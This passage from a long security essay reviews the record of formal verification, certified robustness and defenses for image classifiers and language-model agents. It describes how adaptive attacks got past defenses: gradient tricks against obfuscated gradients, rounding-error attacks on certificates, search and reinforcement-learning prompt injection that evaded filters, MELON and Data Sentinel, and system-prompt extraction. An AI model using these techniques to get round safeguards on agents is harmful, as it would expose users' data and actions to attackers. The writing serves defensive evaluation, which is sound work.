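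Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, so the developers had proved something other than what they wanted, and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. That is a good result for verification, since distributed protocols are notoriously easy to get wrong. But an attacker who knew these results would start where the proved part passes data to something else.

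The same pattern appeared in 2026, when AI agents did most of the proving. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small operating system kernel that compiles to 8,725 machine instructions, with a proof of about 1.6 million lines. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel, but also one in the mathematical model of the processor and one in a tool that translates that model for another proof checker. The theorems depend on the processor model being correct.

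### A certified radius for image classifiers

Randomized smoothing is a certified defense for image classifiers that passes most of this audit. Attackers can often make a classifier mistake a cat for something else by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. For randomized smoothing, the limit is a distance from the original picture, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the exact distance in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

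The method works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every color value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. If that answer is "cat", nobody can change it by moving the picture less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the probability that the classifier answers "cat" for a noisy copy. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, which converts a probability back to *z*. *R* is a straight-line distance, calculated by squaring the change in every color value, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

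If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 about 99% of the time. This makes *R* about 1.16.

The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance *d*, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The move does the most damage if the classifier answers "cat" for everything on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker heads straight for that boundary. The share of "cat" answers then falls from *p* to

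Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.5 cuts the share from 99% to about 91%, and a move of 1 cuts it to about 63%. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and another answer could win. No classifier with the same *p* can do worse than this, whatever happens inside the network, so the theorem applies even to large networks that nobody understands in detail.

The theorem holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and can choose any change shorter than *R*. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, it will still make that mistake after any such change.

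More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also hides detail, so *p* tends to fall. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their best classifier gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the test pictures.

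A certified radius of 1.16 excludes even some very small changes to a picture. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values, which smoothing measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white moves the picture by √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius. Screens usually divide the same scale into 255 steps, and brightening the whole picture by one step moves it by √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object it shows usually moves it much further. The classifier may still label all of these pictures correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it, and an attacker can use changes that the certificate doesn't cover.

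The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used rounding errors to attack certified classifiers. Their program finds the direction in which the smallest change to the input would change the classifier's answer, and moves the input that way by exactly the certified radius. It then tries many nearby values, differing only in distant decimal places, until one changes the answer. When ordinary software measured the size of the change, the attack succeeded in more than half of the tests on randomly generated linear classifiers, in up to 23% on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and in up to 15% on a neural network. If the certificates had been correct, every rate would have been 0%. When Jin and colleagues required the true size of the change to lie within the radius, the rates were lower but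 still above zero.

Jin and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, whose radius has a simple exact formula, and a network that a separate verification program had certified. Randomized smoothing also assumes that computers can represent real numbers exactly. A certificate that failed only at the thirteenth decimal place would probably matter little to an owner, since pictures just outside the radius were never protected. But the errors can be much larger in some models, and subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 from the radius did not always stop the attack. The researchers recommend interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower limit for each number, so that the proof accounts for rounding and applies to what the computer does.

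### What machine checking adds

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Formal proofs about real software used to take experts years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from the company and its partner Theorem report that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks.

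EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each theorem states that the test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, not just the sample a fuzz test would try.

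The theorems hold for a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. An image library that never crashed could turn every photograph upside down and still satisfy them.

The choice of processor matters too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the Anthropic team's remark that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different system library. Leip's company, the security firm Zellic, is extending such proofs to the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. One of its first theorems assumes the exact processor of the firm's development machine and allows the program to crash while starting up. Engineers can compare each of these conditions with their own system, which they cannot do with a claim that software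 is "formally verified".

Proof checkers have had bugs, including a recent one in Lean, but an error in the statement being proved is usually the bigger worry. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a two-line example. It appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

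That mistake is harmless in one respect, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the email author defines Sent(*u*, *s*) in Lean as the set of messages that the gate has approved, and defines the gate as a function that approves only members of Allowed(*u*). Lean will certify the theorem because these definitions make it true, regardless of what a real assistant sends.

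A proof can also cover less than the reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 results that came with such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who assumed that the included Lean code verified the main theorem would have been wrong in roughly one case out of eight.

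Comparing the formal statement with the claim can take a Lean expert a minute, or it can be a large project. The AI company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Buzzard estimated that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. Somebody also has to run the checker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a project for which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling the proof, and Buzzard declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent a machine that could compile it.

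Machine checking therefore removes most of the reading, but not all of it. For the messaging app Signal, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of checked proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions, so a person reads one line for every 250 that the computer checks. The theorems connect the security of Signal's protocol, including its handshake, to the unmodified machine code of its standard implementation. In 2017, no proof linked WPA2's handshake to its encryption, or its design to its code.

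People still decide what the trusted lines contain. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) let AI agents write proofs about parts of a widely used compression library, but humans controlled the models and specifications. Their theorems concern a form of the library's C source code. In 2024 someone slipped a backdoor into the library's build process, and a proof about the source would not have revealed it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modeling. They work for a company that sells such services, but the record since WPA2 supports their argument.

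A long formal appendix used to show at least that the author had spent months thinking about the design. Now an author can generate one with an AI model in an afternoon, so readers should give a proposal credit for what its theorem covers and very little for including one.

The property worth proving about a software library is often easy to define, because "does not crash" has a clear meaning in terms of machine instructions. This is rarely true of AI safety proposals. A proof assistant could check the email gate's one-line proof instantly, but no one can yet write a definition of Allowed(*u*) that decides, for every request in ordinary English, which replies the owner would accept. Defining the property is even harder for Guaranteed Safe AI, a research program that aims to prove how an AI system will affect the world outside the computer. Until someone defines Allowed(*u*), the evidence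 about the gate has to come from how similar filters have performed under attack.

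## The record of defenses for image classifiers

Researchers have been publishing and breaking defenses for image classifiers for more than ten years. This is an unusually long record of how machine-learning defenses hold up against skilled attackers. Readers can use it to work out a base rate, the share of comparable past designs that held or failed.

These defenses are meant to stop adversarial examples, which are barely altered pictures that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Randomized smoothing limits the attacker by the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, while many of the tests below limit how much the attacker may change any single color value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, the usual limit on each color value is 8 steps on the 255-step scale.

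### Following the slope

A classifier gives each possible label a score and outputs the label with the highest score. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how much a small increase in each color value in a picture would raise or lower each score. These rates of change make up the gradient.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 3 points above "dog" for one picture. Suppose also that color values run from 0 to 1, and that increasing any one of them changes this lead by 0.05 times the increase, upward for some values and downward for others. Changing one value by 8/255 then changes the lead by less than 0.002 points. Changing all 3,072 by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the lead, cuts it by about 4.8 points, so the classifier labels the picture "dog". If the attacker picked the directions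 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and the lead would typically change by less than 0.1 points.

In a real network the slopes change as the picture changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the slopes and steps again, often hundreds of times:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))).

*x*ₜ is the picture after *t* steps, and *L*, the loss, is a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, though this attack uses only its signs, and α is the size of each step. Clip brings any color value past the limit back to it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes gradient search as the most widely adopted way to make adversarial examples, and the choice of *L* as the key to adapting it. Against a classifier with a detector, for example, the attacker needs an *L*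 that also falls when the detector flags the picture.

### Thirty of thirty-two

Three studies supply most of the record. No defense appears in more than one of them.

| Year | Defenses tested | Evaded or weakened | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 10 | Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures |
| 2018 | 9 | 7 | Six fell completely and one partly |
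| 2020 | 13 | 13 | All did worse than their designers had reported, and most did no better than an undefended or simpler model |

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label altered pictures correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect such pictures and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. They considered an attacker who did not know the detector existed, one who knew its training method but could not inspect it, and one who could inspect both the detector and the classifier.

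Six of the ten detectors did much worse than advertised even against the attacker who knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack than the designers had. One detector caught 99% of pictures made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best copy they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. The attacker who could see everything evaded all ten detectors.

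One detector relied on a real difference between normal and attacked images, but that difference came from the particular test images used. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the pixels near the border are almost always zero. Standard attacks change them slightly, and the detector picked up those changes. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and attacked images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who understood the detector might have evaded it by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

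*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested defenses from a single year of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. ICLR had accepted 13 papers on defenses that year, according to Athalye and colleagues' talk on the study. The study tested the nine that claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no formal proof. Only two held up, and both were forms of adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on attacked pictures.

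Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses in 2017, about a third had by 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. The results did not improve, however. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defense, without changing it to fit their own.

One such defense was a detector that added random noise to a picture and checked how much the classifier's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that are either on the edge between two labels, where noise easily changes the label, or labeled with unusually high confidence, and the detector caught both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures until the classifier scored them almost the same as an ordinary picture of something else. Once they adjusted the attack to account for the noise, the detector caught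 none of the altered pictures, though it still wrongly flagged some ordinary ones.

### Hiding the slope

Seven of the nine ICLR defenses shared a flaw that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Such a defense hides the gradients that an attacker follows but leaves the classifier vulnerable. A standard attack fails without usable gradients, so the designers conclude that the classifier is robust.

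A designer can hide the slopes by adding a processing stage whose slope is zero. Thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 gives a slope of zero because the row doesn't change until the value passes 0.7. Athalye and colleagues used the real classifier to get its answers but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they calculated slopes. Accuracy under attack was 30%, down from the 80% that the designers had reported.

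Another defense also hid the slopes, by resizing and padding every picture at random before classifying it, so slopes calculated for one version were wrong for the next. Its designers dismissed an attack over many more random versions as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the slopes over random versions and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third defense, PixelDefend, cleaned each picture with such a long chain of calculations that the slopes became uselessly small or large. The same attackers approximated that chain and cut accuracy from 46% to 9%.

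In 2020 a defense called k-Winners-Take-All deliberately hid the slopes. An ordinary network passes a set of numbers from each layer to the next. This defense keeps only the largest of them, the top tenth in the tested version, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which numbers are kept, so the scores jump. The defense's reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 50.0% with adversarial training and 13.1% without it.

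Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the designers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, so they began with 400. The loss jumped about, and the search seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the scores around a single picture and saw a series of small plateaus. A slope calculated on one plateau says nothing about the next, and a change of far less than 0.1% could be enough to reach it. Their solution was to ignore the plateaus and measure the general trend. At each step they calculated the slopes at 20,000 randomly altered versions of the picture and averaged them:

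*g*(*x*) = average of ∇*L*(*x* + δ), where δ is random noise.

They followed *g* for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.16% with adversarial training and to zero without it.

This attack needs about two million gradient calculations for each picture. Athalye and colleagues had argued earlier that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust. That seems right if the attacker has a private copy of the classifier, but it would be less convincing if the attacker could query the system only a few times before somebody noticed.

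### What lasted

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each training picture, the designer runs the gradient search to find a harmful change, then adjusts the network so that it classifies the changed picture correctly. If θ stands for the network's settings, *y* for the correct label and ε for the limit on each color value, training looks for

min over θ of the average of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ)].

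The maximum is the attacker's best change, and the minimum is the designer's best reply. Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so the result depends on how good the search for it is.

The version of adversarial training that Aleksander Madry and others published in 2018 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it, which was consistent with its designers' claims. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now puts it at 44.04%. It held up partly because its designers claimed so little. Thermometer encoding, which its designers had combined with adversarial training, at first appeared to keep 80% accuracy but then fell to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained it against an attack that could not follow the model's gradients, so it never learned to resist one that could. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations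 were worse than adversarial training alone.

RobustBench runs a standard set of attacks on each model and reports its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures the model still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench lowers the score if somebody finds a stronger attack. An undefended model gets 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right but has a robust accuracy of zero. The best defended model, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, gets 93.68% right and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. On a harder task with 100 kinds of object, the best robust accuracy listed is 42.66%.

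That is real progress since 2018, but an attacker limited to tiny changes still fools the best CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of the pictures. Adversarial training has survived in the sense that its measured accuracy has stayed close to what its designers reported, but it offers nothing like the guarantee in the email example.

Adding components to a good model can still produce false gains. One group added an operation called MeanSparse to the best model on the leaderboard, and its robust accuracy under the standard attacks rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack that took MeanSparse into account reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without MeanSparse.

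According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training is still difficult with large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others.

### How far AI agents get unaided

By 2025 AI agents had automated some adaptive attacks, though Tramèr and colleagues had written in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of a defense and 1,000 pictures, and asked them to alter the pictures so that the defense would misclassify them. It counted a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures fell below half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 versions of defenses from 46 research papers, with the messy code researchers usually publish, and 24 exercises that teachers had rewritten to be easy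 to study.

In the first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research defenses, while an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 exercises. Most of the failures on research code came before the attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the required form and computed gradients for 22 of them. A single-step attack worked on 13, and a full multi-step search worked on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain.

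By July 2025 the agents' results had improved. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defenses. All the agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises.

Agents have since become much better programmers, and better programmers can overcome obstacles such as old software libraries. Agents have also started to improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 37% is therefore best read as a minimum for what current agents could do.

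Even in early 2025, trying to break a defense cost only between $0.51 and $3.74, so a designer has little excuse not to try. A failed attempt would be weak evidence of safety. A successful one needs checking too, because Carlini and colleagues warn that some of their versions of the defenses are simplified or badly tuned, and that breaking one does not settle whether the original design works.

### Choosing a denominator

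Thirty out of 32 is a failure rate of 94%, but a different count gives a very different rate for the same field. When Carlini and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose defenses against adversarial examples, and just over thirty published defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Dividing the second number by the first gives a failure rate of about 2%, which is meaningless because hardly anybody has attacked the rest, and often nobody easily could. The team chose 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different designs, and could get the code from only 46 of them to run.

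RobustBench lists 98 defended models for CIFAR-10, and only five have a robust accuracy below 10%. But its organisers try to exclude defenses that merely confuse gradient searches, and most of the 2018 defenses failed because they did only that. Many of the 98 are also variants of adversarial training, so one successful idea counts many times. Under the *AutoAdvExBench* rule, rather than a 10% threshold, 15 of the 98 count as broken, and Madry's original version of adversarial training comes within half a percentage point of being one of them.

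"Broken" also has a loose meaning in the three studies. Defense-GAN, the defense partly broken in 2018, still classified 55% of the attacked digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues say they were not trying to reduce accuracy to 0%, and that some of the techniques they defeated might still be useful in another form. A model from one of the thirteen papers they examined has a robust accuracy of 43.48% on the leaderboard, about the same as Madry's. The 94% is the share of defenses that did worse than their designers had reported, and some of those defenses still gave some protection.

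Attackers also choose their targets. Researchers seldom consider breaking one defense publishable, so attack papers collect many breaks at once, and failed attacks probably go unpublished. This would make the published failure rate for defenses too high. The three studies are less prone to this bias than most because they followed rules for choosing defenses. Carlini and Wagner took the first papers on detection. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had initially selected, but they left out defenses that resembled one another, so their sample favors new ideas over refinements of old ones.

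The 2018 study comes closest to a full count because it covers every paper at one conference that met its conditions. Seven of the nine defenses failed, or 78%. If those papers were a random sample of similar defenses, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from 40% to 97%, which is wide because the sample is small.

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three studies and *AutoAdvExBench*, so the record partly measures what a few exceptionally good attackers can do. That would be a serious problem for predicting the damage from ordinary criminals, but it matters much less for a claim that no attacker within the threat model can succeed, which one expert can refute. There is also good reason to believe the results, because the attackers published their code and another team independently found a very similar attack on the noise-based detector. In 2020, the designers of twelve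 of the thirteen defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth had not replied.

If a new image defense relies on a new mechanism and reports high accuracy under attack, a reasonable starting estimate is about a nine in ten chance that a determined expert will push that accuracy well below the reported figure. Plain adversarial training with a modest claim is much more likely to hold up, although this distinction is easier to draw now that the results are known. One of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 was called asymmetrical adversarial training, so the name alone is not good evidence that a defense will hold up.

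The designers of all 32 defenses had built and tested them. An unimplemented proposal has passed fewer checks, so if its claim is equally ambitious, this record gives no reason to start with better odds. How well those odds apply to another kind of system is less certain. The email gate is most like the 2017 detectors, because it is also a second program that looks for signs of an attack. A stranger sending emails usually cannot calculate slopes through the gate, which should make the attack harder. But Carlini and Wagner also attacked one detector without access to it. They trained a copy on different pictures and attacked the copy, and the altered pictures fooled the original 98% of the time.

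## The record of defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks

Defenses for language models have a shorter and so far worse record than defenses for image classifiers. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacked eight defenses and got past each of them more than half the time. In their 100 test cases, an agent fetches text, such as an email or a product review, that contains an attacker's instructions. Half the instructions tell the agent to do direct harm, such as moving money, and half tell it to steal private data.

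The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attackers had white-box access to both the model and the defense. They could therefore use gradients, though less directly than with pictures. A word cannot change by 8/255, so the attack uses the gradient to suggest which pieces of text to swap, tries the swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. Against a detector it minimizes a combined loss,

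*L* = α*L*(attack) + (1 − α)*L*(detection),

where *L*(attack) falls as the agent comes closer to obeying, *L*(detection) falls as the detector becomes surer that the text is harmless, and α sets the balance between them.

Without a defense, the original fixed attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Fine-tuning the Vicuna model to resist injections cut its rate to 12%. Adaptive attacks raised every rate on both agents above 50%. One detector had caught 61% of the original attacks but caught only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. These were weak models facing an attacker with full access, so the study alone provides little evidence about a commercial assistant.

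### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested larger models and a wider range of attackers. Their 12 defenses belong to four families:

- Prompting defenses change the text around the stranger's material. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage, found by automated search, that discourages harmful answers.
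- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) use a separate classifier to check what goes into the model or comes out.
- Secret-knowledge defenses (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly knows nothing about.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the team tested the other ten against prompt injection.

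All four kinds of attacker propose a text, see how well it works, keep the best attempts and revise them. The gradient attacker works much like Zhan and colleagues' attack. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained on how well its own attempts score. In the search attack, one language model rewrites promising attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes, who could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt. The researchers tested each defense only against the attackers they thought most likely to beat it.

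The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against RPO in 98% of cases and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in all of them. It also bypassed Data Sentinel every time. The search attack targeted the other eight defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks that checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. MetaSecAlign, which is itself a fine-tuned model, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but search raised it to 96%. The table shows results for the other seven on two commercial models.

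| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
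| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of these defenses, so even a useless defense tested this way would have appeared perfectly secure.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini is a more encouraging exception, because it cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47% without making the agent less useful. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger attack budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not show this.

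On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know how the defense worked, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge. Keeping the design secret therefore stopped about one attack in five, and that protection would end once an attacker read the paper.

The search attack and the competition shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while for every scenario at least one participant succeeded. This comparison favors the participants because it compares as many as several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

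Most individual attempts by people failed. On every model, fewer than 3% of submissions against MELON succeeded. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Participants differed in skill and put more effort into some challenges than others, so raw competition rates are a poor measure of how much a defense contributes.

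### Why each family failed

Prompting defenses rely on the same model that reads the attack to decide whether to follow it. Some repeat the user's request to keep the model on task, but that doesn't help if the attacker presents the harmful action as a step the task requires. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked against these defenses and the types that worked without them.

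Defenses that train the model mostly used ready-made attacks and failed on new ones, often when the attacker imitated the system's own instructions. Adversarial training for image classifiers generates new attacks throughout training, but this is difficult with text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, added an automated attacker to the training of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The attacker found two templates that worked and kept reusing them. The trained model got better at resisting those, but the success rate of a family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

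Filters have to judge text that may be innocent. A note asking an assistant to delete a file could be routine in one office and sabotage in another, and the note alone doesn't give a classifier enough information to distinguish the two. A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate text. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, retrained a detector on their own malicious web pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack on those pages, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for agents given only screenshots and to 77% for agents also given a list of the page's buttons and fields.

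The invented email gate has an advantage over most of these filters because it compares an action with the owner's request. Zhang and colleagues tested DeAction, a web defense that makes the same comparison, but they replaced its guard model with another. For agents that see only screenshots, DeAction cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 92% to 61%, but adaptive attacks raised it to 88%. For the other agents, adaptive attacks succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 89% for fixed attacks on an undefended agent. DeAction also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

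Secret-knowledge defenses look for a side effect of an attack, but an attacker can avoid producing it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, MELON flags them as caused by the untrusted text. Attackers responded with instructions that took effect only in the run with the real request. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags an attack if the model fails to repeat it. The successful attacks redefined the terms of the real task without disrupting the repetition.

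### The gap between static and adaptive results

He and colleagues measured how much static tests underestimate the success of attacks. For each defense, they took the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack, then averaged the success rates of each type across defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap on Llama 3.1 8B was 11.5 points, and the average gap for the two models was 15.8 points.

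However, the static attacks were tested on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks required far more resources, so the researchers tested them on only 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

A fairer comparison asks how much each defense helped against the same attacks on the same cases. The averages for Qwen3-4B make this possible:

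| Defense | Average success of static attacks | Average success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

In the static test, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign each seemed to stop about nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard gave no protection, while MetaSecAlign still stopped more than half. A buyer could not have chosen between them from the static results alone. MetaSecAlign's advantage may not carry over to other settings, since Nasr and colleagues' search got past a much larger version of it 96% of the time.

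### A check in ordinary code

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports one defense that never failed. The researchers put three secrets, such as a login token, in a chatbot's standing instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them through the chat window. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and revised its approach after each round. They call this prompt injection, but the attacker is the chatbot's user, so it is closer to a jailbreak.

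The team compared nine configurations, including one with no defense. Only the two with an output filter held. The filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the standing instructions, and nothing leaked through it in 15,000 attacks. The single defenses without it all gave way within 300 rounds:

| Defense | Round in which it gave way |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
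| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Rules repeated at both ends of the instructions | 277 |

After 25 rounds, none of these five defenses had leaked all of the instructions, and the one that repeated the rules had leaked only a fragment. A short test would have greatly overstated their strength.

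Ordinary code has an advantage here because it can't be persuaded to make an exception. But the screening of incoming messages also included fixed rules in ordinary code, and that screening failed first. The output filter had an easier task, since it had to recognize three known secrets and a known set of instructions rather than every possible way of asking for them.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, though, because the filter and the scoring program both check only for exact copies of the protected text. A reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it would pass the filter and be scored as safe, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing.

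The claim that everything else broke also needs qualifying. A configuration with every defense except the output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. Its worst score was 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no exact copy of a secret got out. These defenses failed to keep the instructions private but did protect the secrets, which are what most owners would care about.

For the email assistant, an exact check could block messages that contain known passwords in plain text or limit mail to addresses on a list. It could not be used to determine whether a reply to a supplier reveals too much, because nobody can list every sentence that would.

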